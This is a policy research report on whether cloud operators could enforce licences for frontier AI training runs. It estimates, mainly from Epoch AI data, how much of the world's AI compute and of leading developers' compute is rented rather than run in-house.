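# How much frontier AI compute sits outside rented cloud capacity

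## Why cloud operators are proposed as a checkpoint, and what lies outside them

Companies train the most capable AI models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in large data centers. This computing power, or compute, is expensive, physical and easy to count, so some researchers have proposed governing AI through it. One idea is to require a licence for the largest training runs. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. It excludes the experiments that precede it and inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests.

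Somebody then has to check that a run has its licence. Many developers rent their compute from another company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which could ask for the licence before letting a run start. Other developers use chips that they or their parent companies operate, so no outside company is in a position to check. A scheme that relies on cloud companies can therefore cover only the share of the world's leading compute that outside companies operate.

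### What a training licence would be

No international AI licence exists, and governments disagree about international regulation. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, President Trump rejected international regulation of AI before the United Nations General Assembly (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Some members of the US Congress want a domestic licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would require a federal permit for advanced AI work.

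*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how licensing could develop from weaker rules. At first, a developer would only notify its government of a planned run. Later, the regulator would ask for a risk assessment covering the capabilities the developer expects, its information security and its testing plans. The assessment could perhaps take the form of a safety case, the structured argument for acceptable safety that nuclear plant operators already submit. Eventually, the developer would need approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national regimes.

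In that design, countries share a standard but each issues its own licences. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give the decision to treaty inspectors instead. It sets two thresholds of training compute and bans training runs above the higher one, with room for some exceptions. For runs between the two, a developer needs written approval before training begins, may use only techniques on an approved list, and must stop if the treaty's technical body orders a pause. Runs below the lower threshold need no approval.

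*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which the licence would be cryptographic. Suitably equipped chips would perform a very large run only with a signed, time-limited permit, which might need signatures from a majority of a group of governments. The authority would revoke the permit by not renewing it.

Cloud companies play a fairly small part in the treaty literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training, two include know-your-customer checks by compute providers (identity checks like those banks make on their clients), and two include licences for developers or users. Only one, by Miotti and colleagues, has all three. Seven include on-site inspections. Having cloud companies check licences is therefore one design among several,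 and the detailed case for it comes from work on national regulation.

### Why the check would fall to companies that rent out compute

Part of the case for using cloud operators as a checkpoint is that compute in general is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give four reasons for this in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. Nobody can acquire or use tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. Chips are physical goods, so a government or a company can withhold them from a particular user. Chips and their use can be measured. And very few firms make the chips, build the machines that produce them, or run data centers large enough to hold them.

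Companies that rent out compute are proposed as a checkpoint because they sit between the chips and the developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed account, points out that each company usually serves several AI developers, so a regulator has fewer firms to deal with. These companies also meter their customers already, and can identify the very few who use enough compute to matter. Governments already give private firms similar duties. Banks must verify their clients and block illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. Operator-based enforcement would apply the same arrangement to AI. The operator, which is the organisation that runs a cluster day to day and can see or cut off its use, would have to check that a large training run has a licence, and refuse or stop the run if it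 has none.

Cloud operators have cut off customers before, though not an AI developer that fills whole data centers. Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a case that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites as a precedent. The case is good evidence that an operator can cut off a customer, but weaker evidence that it would cut off a developer of that size, in which it may have invested billions.

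An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), stated the underlying premise: AI needs so much compute that most designers and users of AI cannot practically build and maintain their own data centers. That is surely true of most of them, but the premise is weakest for the handful of very rich developers that a licence for the largest training runs would cover. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the US executive order on AI of October 2023 made the related assumption that cloud providers were reliable intermediaries, and its revocation in January 2025 left the accuracy of their reporting untested against anyone trying to evade it.

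### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. A provider secures its buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals a model or disrupts its use. It records who its customers are and how much compute they use. It verifies by comparing what customers declare with what they do, and it enforces by restricting or withdrawing access.

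If a developer asked to rent 60,000 chips for three months, the rental company would confirm who the customer is and who ultimately controls it, using something like the enhanced due diligence that banks apply to risky clients. It would ask what the chips were for and, if they were for a run above the threshold, require proof of the licence before granting access. During the job, it would compare the hours and pattern of use with the customer's declaration. If a customer licensed for one run seemed to be conducting a larger one, the company would question the customer, then perhaps reduce the number of chips, and eventually end the service and report the customer to the regulator.

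Some of these duties are easier than others. Closing a customer's account is routine, and so is record keeping, since companies need the records for billing. Security at the large companies is decent against opportunistic thieves, but Heim and colleagues judge it insufficient against well-resourced and persistent experts. Verification is uncertain, and licence checks depend on it, because an operator cannot refuse an unlicensed training run that it has mistaken for something else.

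### What an operator can see without reading the customer's code

Cloud companies' billing systems record which chips a customer rents, how the network connects them and for how many hours, all of which the customer would find hard to falsify. Their maintenance systems record electricity use and the traffic between machines. Some companies also measure activity inside each machine, such as how busy the chips are and how fast data moves through their memory. They do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, and by design they usually cannot.

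An operator can try to tell from such data what kind of job is running. A frontier training run of 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. Inference looks different because users' requests come and go. Heim and colleagues report a test in which classifiers, trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing center, distinguished AI jobs of ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Classifying jobs in a commercial cloud would be harder. Researchers had mostly produced the labelled jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and an error rate of 5 percent may be too high when each false alarm means accusing a customer before a regulator. Changes in training methods also change the patterns that a classifier has to recognize.

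Cloud operators can measure a job's size more easily than they can identify its type. They multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the time in use and the share of rated speed that real jobs achieve. The result is an upper limit on any single run within the customer's allocation. Heim and colleagues estimate this way that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a common regulatory threshold, needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. Their figure seems higher than necessary. The same chips, over the same period and at the same utilisation, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. A smaller cluster would therefore be enough, and a rule that covered only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some runs that need a licence.

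Since developers use chips of many makes, any such count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses a fleet's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divides each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion and multiplies by the number of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, or about 0.66 of an H100, so about 700,000 of them come to roughly 460,000 H100e. That is close to the 470,000 that Epoch gives for about that many chips at one campus. The unit measures only rated speed, leaving out memory, networking and how well a developer's software uses the hardware.

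A customer could try to avoid detection by splitting a run among several operators, as money launderers split payments to stay below reporting thresholds, or by altering the job so that it no longer looks like training. Both methods would add expense and reduce efficiency, which may be enough to deter customers when a run is worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Few operators have large enough clusters, which also makes evasion harder. A developer that runs its own chips doesn't need to disguise its training, because no outside operator is monitoring it.

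### Layers of control over a cluster

The phrase "its own chips" can refer to several kinds of control. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, distinguishes between the supporting infrastructure, the hardware and the digital resources the hardware produces. Identifying who could check a licence requires dividing these further into land and building, power, chips, daily operation and use.

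Many owners of computing hardware keep it in someone else's data center, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord manages cooling, connectivity, security, the power supply and some of the hardware's upkeep. It can therefore see who comes in, roughly how much equipment there is, and how much electricity and network capacity the tenant uses, but not which jobs are running. It could lock the doors or switch off a hall, but the lease and the law determine whether it may do so over a missing licence. By the survey's estimate, 30 to 50 percent of all computing hardware is colocated, although in 2023 large AI clusters seemed to be mostly in buildings that belonged to the hardware's owner.

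An electricity supplier sees less than a landlord, in most cases only the site's total power draw. That is enough to estimate the size of the fleet. Researchers have classified some scientific computing jobs from power data alone, but a single campus meter combines training with everything else on the site. The supplier's only remedy is to cut the power, which stops licensed work along with unlicensed work, including any models serving the public. The work would not stop immediately, because data centers keep batteries and diesel generators for outages.

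Legal ownership of the chips gives little control over their use. The owner may be a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up to hold the chips and lease them to whoever runs them. It knows how many chips it bought and whether the payments arrive, and a lease would normally let it take the chips back after a default. But it can't see what jobs the chips are running or shut them off. Permits built into the chips would change this by adding a check at the ownership layer that no operator could waive.

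A cloud operator can both observe the jobs on its machines and stop them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on countries that want control over their own AI systems, argues that control lies in the day-to-day running of a system, with whoever can monitor it, decide what it should do and carry out that decision. Cloud operators fit this description well. They have records of the chips and hours used, measure power and traffic, and can end one job without disturbing the others. They can see less when they rent out bare machines, on which the customer installs and manages all the software. Even then, as Heim and colleagues note, the provider still controls the network, which a training run across thousands of machines needs.

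Only the user knows what the run is for, what data go into it and what it is expected to produce. The user can also stop it at any moment. But the licence is meant to bind the user, so the user's own knowledge cannot serve as the check.

The table below places six common arrangements on these layers. It leaves out the electricity supplier, which is usually an outside company in all six. A government that runs its own supercomputer for its own models belongs with the first row.

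| Arrangement | Building and power systems | Chips | Daily operation | Use | Outside operator to check a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-owned cluster (most of xAI's compute before SpaceX bought the company) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |
| Parent-company cluster (Google's chips for its AI division, Google DeepMind) | Parent | Parent | Parent | Division of the parent | No |
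| Leased building with own chips (colocation) | Landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer | No; the landlord controls only space and power |
| Chips leased from a financing vehicle | Developer or landlord | Financing vehicle | Developer | Developer | No; the vehicle holds title only |
| Campus built for one tenant (Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, for Anthropic) | Cloud company or landlord | Cloud company | Normally the cloud company | One developer | Yes, while the cloud company still runs the machines |
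| Ordinary cloud rental (Oracle's 20,000 H100s for xAI in 2024) | Cloud company or landlord | Cloud company, or a supplier to it | Cloud company | Many customers | Yes |

Verification should be easier at a single-tenant campus than in an ordinary cloud, because the operator knows whose jobs fill the site, but enforcement should be harder, because a refusal could idle a campus that has no other customer. The campus's entry in the last column depends on who runs the machines from day to day, which companies rarely publish. If the tenant's engineers take over that work, the cloud company only leases out the site and its chips, and the campus moves to the uncovered side of the table even though its ownership hasn't changed.

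### Owned compute and compute outside the rented cloud

Whether cloud companies can check compute depends on whether it is rented or in-house, not on who owns the chips. With rented compute, one company runs the chips and another company, unrelated or only partly related, uses them under contract, while in-house compute is what a developer or its parent runs for its own use. In the table's leased building, the developer owns the chips but not the site, and in the arrangement with a financing vehicle it may own neither. In both cases the developer runs the cluster itself, and no outsider would ask it for a licence.

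Counting by ownership can also miss rented compute. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips but rents part of it to others, including Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI division. Those chips belong to a company that trains frontier models, but they are still rented compute with an outside operator. A cluster's status can also change while its owner stays the same. SpaceX used its Colossus 1 data center for its own AI division until May 2026, when it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. If SpaceX still runs the machines, about 280,000 H100e gained an outside operator when the tenant changed.

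The industry's vocabulary is confusing because companies speak of "buying" cloud capacity when they acquire no chips, so a headline about a developer buying compute may well describe a rental. Even *Compute at Scale* defines in-house use as use by the company that owns the hardware, which would misclassify a developer that leases its chips from investors and runs them itself.

The available statistics assign AI compute to its owners or users, but not to its operators. One Epoch AI dataset assigns chips to owners, informally and without strict legal criteria, and Epoch warns that outside investors own some sites jointly with the technology company, including some of xAI's data centers. Another dataset, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents, assigns compute to the developers that use it. Finding out who could check a licence requires comparing the two datasets and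 working out from contracts and company statements who operates the compute.

### Internal provision

Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" because it also covers firms, such as Meta, that supply compute mainly to themselves. They also say that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its use as internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. Under a law with that definition, Google would have to keep records on Google DeepMind, verify its large training runs and refuse those without a licence, as it would for an outside customer.

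The clause closes a legal loophole, and any serious statute would need something like it, but it does not provide an independent checker. When the developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress, and Heim and colleagues accept that this gives them unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They expect in-house compute to weaken verification and enforcement in particular. That seems right, because a company has its own reasons to protect its models from theft and log how it uses its chips, but no commercial reason to expose its own unlicensed training. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to inspect such clusters directly or rely on whistleblowers, and they compare the problem to that of corporations that run their own banks.

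A firm can therefore be subject to the law and still have nobody outside it to verify the licence. The coverage gap is the share of relevant compute for which no outside operator would verify the licence, whatever duties the law places on the firm that runs it.

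## Who owns the world's AI chips

Measuring the coverage gap has to start with chip ownership, which outsiders can roughly estimate because chip makers publish their revenue and say a little about their customers. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It estimates that Google held about 5 million of these, and that 71 percent belonged to the five US hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center businesses (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle). Public evidence supports only a rough minimum for how much of this compute the five run for their own use.

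### From revenue to a number of chips

Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides each maker's revenue by an average price per chip, taken from press reports and industry analysts. For example, AMD, a US rival of Nvidia, disclosed $390 million in 2025 sales to China of the MI308X, a chip designed for that market. At an average price of $12,000, that comes to 32,500 chips. Nvidia sells several generations of chips at once, so Epoch also has to estimate each generation's share of sales. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate how many are sold. For Amazon's Trainium chips and the Chinese company Huawei's chips, Epoch relies on company disclosures and outside estimates instead.

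Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100e. For example, it counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. Epoch says the conversion is most accurate for training, because raw speed usually limits training more than memory does. That suits this report, since the licence would cover training runs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 20 million. An earlier release, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had put the total at more than 15 million. Adding up the chips by maker gives about the same result as the 2026 figures. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google's TPUs came to about 3.7 million. Amazon had deployed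 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 0.9 million H100e. That leaves a little over 2 million for AMD, Huawei and Amazon's other chips, which is plausible.

### Dividing the chips among their buyers

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute and has many customers, so its sales are the hardest to allocate. The company regularly discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers. For most of 2025, it attributed about half to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Including Meta, which is not a cloud provider, would have raised the share to about 60 percent. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported "slightly over 50%" for all five companies together, so their combined share had fallen even though the reported figure barely changed.

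Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide the group's purchases among its members. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch reconciles the two sets of estimates into rounded shares of Nvidia's total revenue. It then divides each share by 0.88, the fraction of that revenue that came from data centers, on the assumption that hyperscalers buy none of Nvidia's other products. Meta's 9.5 percent of total revenue, for example, becomes 11 percent of data center revenue.

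These shares mostly describe 2024. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025, so an error in that year's shares matters more than one in any earlier year's. Epoch adjusts the shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the buyers' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, which seems wrong for a company expanding its AI work so quickly. Epoch raises Meta to about 13 percent, keeps Microsoft at 21, and puts Amazon and Google at about 9 each and Oracle at 7 to 8. Oracle's share is less certain than the others because few analysts have covered it.

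The biggest buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at about one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

Other chips are easier to assign. Epoch gives all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, since it knows of no completed sales to outsiders before 2026. It attributes Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Ownership of AMD's chips is less certain, because the only detailed breakdown is Omdia's for 2024, in which Meta took about half of AMD's main AI chip and Microsoft about 30 percent. For 2025, Epoch assumes a range of 30 to 60 percent for Meta's share.

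Epoch bases its estimates for SpaceX and CoreWeave on their data centers instead of chip sales. It counts about 550,000 H100e at SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 sites near Memphis at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI clouds, publishes its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts at that date. Epoch divides the added capacity by the power that each type of chip needs, adds chips probably awaiting installation, and gets about 852,000 H100e. To test this estimate, Epoch calculated that the working chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The match supports Epoch's calculation for CoreWeave, but hyperscalers disclose far less about their AI chips, so nobody can test the estimates for them as closely.

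### How Epoch expresses the uncertainty

Epoch AI combines these inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the number of chips sold or Meta's share of them, from a range that Epoch considers plausible, then calculates each owner's total. Epoch repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave) and publishes the median result, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It estimates that Google owns 4.98 million H100e (range 4.25 to 5.85 million) and Meta 2.31 million (range 1.87 to 2.84 million).

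The ranges depend on the analysts' estimates of each company's share and on Epoch's judgement of how far to trust them. If Bloomberg and Omdia made the same mistake, the simulation would not reveal it. Google's range comes from separate draws for its Nvidia chips and its TPUs, so an error common to both would make the true range wider. Overlaps between companies' ranges also need careful interpretation, since they may come only from uncertainty about the total number of Nvidia chips, and a higher total would raise both companies' holdings together.

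### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI's original ownership figures did not account for chips smuggled into mainland China in breach of US export controls. It has since estimated these separately, at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Nvidia earned revenue on these chips, so they should already be in the world total, but under the wrong owner. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The top of the range is 8 percent of the world total, which would change the estimate for China a great deal but the hyperscalers' share very little.

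Microsoft obtains compute from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, but an ownership count attributes that compute to the smaller clouds. Joint ownership is a smaller problem. Epoch, for example, assigns all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX's AI division, and the outside investors who own part of it don't run the chips.

The delay between sale and operation has a larger effect. A chip maker records revenue when it delivers its hardware, often to a company that builds servers. The servers must then be shipped to a data center and installed. Epoch AI assumes this takes between one and a half and six months. Purchases have grown so fast that the most recent quarter's chips make up a large part of any fleet, so even a short delay leaves many chips idle. Epoch estimates that only 69 percent of Google's chips and 74 percent of Meta's were running at the end of 2025, with wide ranges around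 both figures.

The estimate also omits chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold or delivered, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so its fleet is somewhat larger than the estimate.

### The shares at the end of 2025

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with a world total of 20 million H100e. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and the figure for all other owners come from subtraction. The shares do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

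| Owner | H100e | Share of the total | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 25% | About half cloud, half internal |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 12% | Internal |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | About 6.9 million | 35% | Cloud and internal, with no published split |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Cloud |
| SpaceX (Colossus 1 and 2) | 0.55 million | 3% | Internal until May 2026 |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | About 1 million | 5% | Mixed |
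| All others | About 3.4 million | 17% | Mostly unknown; many are smaller clouds |

Epoch AI's current figure for the five hyperscalers' combined share is 71 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI has also put the share at about two-thirds in a newsletter item and at over 70 percent in its April 2026 announcement of the ownership dataset. The difference between two-thirds and 71 percent is about 0.9 million H100e, less than the width of the range for Google alone.

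Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of that calculation because the data were not yet final. Epoch AI's sales estimates extend to Nvidia's quarter ending in July 2026 and show how quickly the end-2025 figures are becoming outdated. The computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is more than half of all the TPU compute Google had accumulated by the end of 2025, although some TPUs now go directly to Anthropic.

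The trade press report *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch data on more than 60 large sites with about 12 million H100e, a little over a quarter of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of roughly 44 million H100e in July 2026. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the sites were still under construction and the 12 million may include capacity that did not yet exist. None of these sources gives newer shares by owner.

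### Why ownership does not settle who could check a licence

A hyperscaler can rent its chips to other companies, give them to its own AI researchers, or use them in products such as search and advertising. Only the rented chips have an outside operator. Epoch AI calls the ranking of these three uses "quite unclear to us". Meta had no cloud division, so it kept its chips for its own use. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon have very large cloud businesses but also have their own AI divisions and products, and neither publishes how it divides its compute.

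Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that "approximately half or just over half" of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026. According to Epoch AI, she also expected about half to go there in 2025, but never said what the split measures. It could be electrical power, money or computing speed. Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so if cloud customers receive more of the newest chips, the half of power or spending that Google keeps for itself could provide noticeably less than half of its H100e.

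Not all of the cloud half is rented compute in the sense that matters for a licence, either. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) describes a cloud business that sells both access to chips, with leading AI developers among the buyers, and Google's own Gemini models. Customers were sending more than 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per minute to Gemini and Google's other models through the direct programming interface. When a bank uses Gemini through Google Cloud, Google is running its own model on its own chips, with no outside operator involved.

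### A rough minimum for in-house compute

These disclosures are enough for a minimum estimate of all the compute that companies ran for themselves at the end of 2025. It takes half of Google's fleet, all of Meta's and the two Colossus sites:

0.5 × 4.98 + 2.31 + 0.55 ≈ 5.4 million H100e

The central figure is about 27 percent of the 20 million sold. Setting every input to the low end of Epoch's range gives 4.5 million, or 23 percent, and setting every input to the high end gives 6.3 million, or 32 percent. If only 40 percent of Google's H100e were internal, which is possible because the unit is unclear, the central figure would fall to 4.9 million.

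Excluding chips that were not yet running changes the share less than one might expect. Epoch estimates that the same three companies had about 4 million H100e in use in-house. If other owners had also installed 69 to 74 percent of their chips, those 4 million would be 27 to 28 percent of the world's working compute.

The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out several large categories. It doesn't count the compute Google uses to serve its own models to cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses that models from Google's AI division account for about 35 percent of the cloud half, with a range of 20 to 61 percent. Counting that part as in-house would add 0.9 million H100e and bring the in-house total to 6.2 million, or 31 percent. Internal use at Microsoft and Amazon could add more. Each 10 percent of the 6.9 million H100e at Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that is used internally would raise the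 in-house share by about 3.5 percentage points. The estimate also leaves out Chinese companies, governments and smaller private owners such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training compute in September 2025.

But much of the 5.4 million has nothing to do with frontier AI. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and Google uses chips for advertising, search and self-driving cars. A licence for the largest training runs would rarely cover that work. The 20 million total also includes other uses, since most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The in-house share among the companies that a licence is meant for could therefore be well above or below 27 percent.

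## How much of the leading developers' compute is rented

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute were using about 6.1 million H100e, and they rented roughly half of it. The central estimate for the in-house share is 51 percent, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent, mainly because Google and Meta don't publish how much of their compute goes to frontier AI.

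Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the largest US developers has available for research, training and inference, including idle chips. The dataset covers OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's division for frontier and basic AI research) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). As with its ownership figures, Epoch runs a simulation and publishes the median and a 90 percent interval. The table gives the results for December 2025, before SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic.

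| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval, million H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | A guessed share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity, and Amazon's campuses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | A guessed share of Meta's fleet |
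| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | The known size of its sites |

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over time. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's chief financial officer, puts it at about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. That figure measures electrical power, so the amount of computing power it represents depends on the type of chip.

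An H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt can run nearly 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1,210 H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. On that assumption, OpenAI's fleet averages roughly 900 H100e per megawatt, and its 1.9 gigawatts comes to about 1.7 million H100e.

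The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figure refers to a data center's total power, which includes cooling and electrical losses, or its IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Epoch gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant total power, its fleet would be only a little over 1 million H100e. The lower figure is unlikely because OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, at typical rental prices, implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the power-based estimate.

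All of OpenAI's compute counts as rented here. Friar describes the company's approach as "partnering rather than owning", and Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024. Nvidia, in its annual report for the year to January 2026, also describes a large indirect customer that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It calls this customer an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses for itself.

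### Anthropic: a rival's estimate and two campuses

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a figure that OpenAI supplied. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo that put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was using the memo to argue that its computing infrastructure gave it a lasting lead (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch allows for this with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

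Anthropic's mix of chips also differs from OpenAI's. Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of Anthropic's power, judging from the size of the campuses Amazon built for it. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and Google TPUs. The blended average is 865 H100e per megawatt, and multiplying it by the median capacity of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

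Amazon's sites are a partial check on Anthropic's total. Anthropic was probably the only or main user of the 470,000 H100e at the Project Rainier campus. Amazon had roughly another 200,000 at a site in Mississippi, which at least one industry analyst also attributes to Anthropic. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic used 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's own chips. It also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs in significant numbers, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

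Anthropic's spending suggests a somewhat lower figure. Press reports put its 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, 42 percent of OpenAI's, whereas the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The difference is partly because Anthropic grew quickly late in the year. Its prospectus, published in October 2026, shows compute and infrastructure expenses of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). For the full year, these expenses were 160 percent of revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Reported revenue was $4.5 billion, which puts the expenses at about $7.2 billion for the year and means Anthropic spent about twice as much in the second half as in the first.

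The prospectus also allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's year-end fleet. Spending in the second half of 2025 ran at an annual rate of about $9.7 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports spending of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting that from the half-year total of $8.945 billion gives an annual rate of about $13.4 billion for the first quarter. Long-term contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, which would put the fleet at 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e, mostly below Epoch's median. Those prices are for Nvidia chips, and Anthropic probably paid less because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper. Still, nothing in the spending suggests that OpenAI's memo understated Anthropic's compute.

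Anthropic's compute also counts as entirely rented. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, and the first data center under its new strategy of directly leasing chips opened that year.

### Google DeepMind: the calculation in full

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with all the AI chips that Google owns and narrows them down. It multiplies the fleet by the share that is up and running, then by the share of running chips that serve DeepMind's research or models:

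4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The last factor is the hardest to estimate. Starting from Google's roughly even split between cloud and internal uses, Epoch estimates that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products use 57 percent of the internal half:

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

The 35 percent is for business customers' use of Gemini, Google's family of models. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in AI sales to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Google's business customers probably used less than that for Gemini. About 1.7 million H100e of the cloud half was running, so a share above one half is unlikely.

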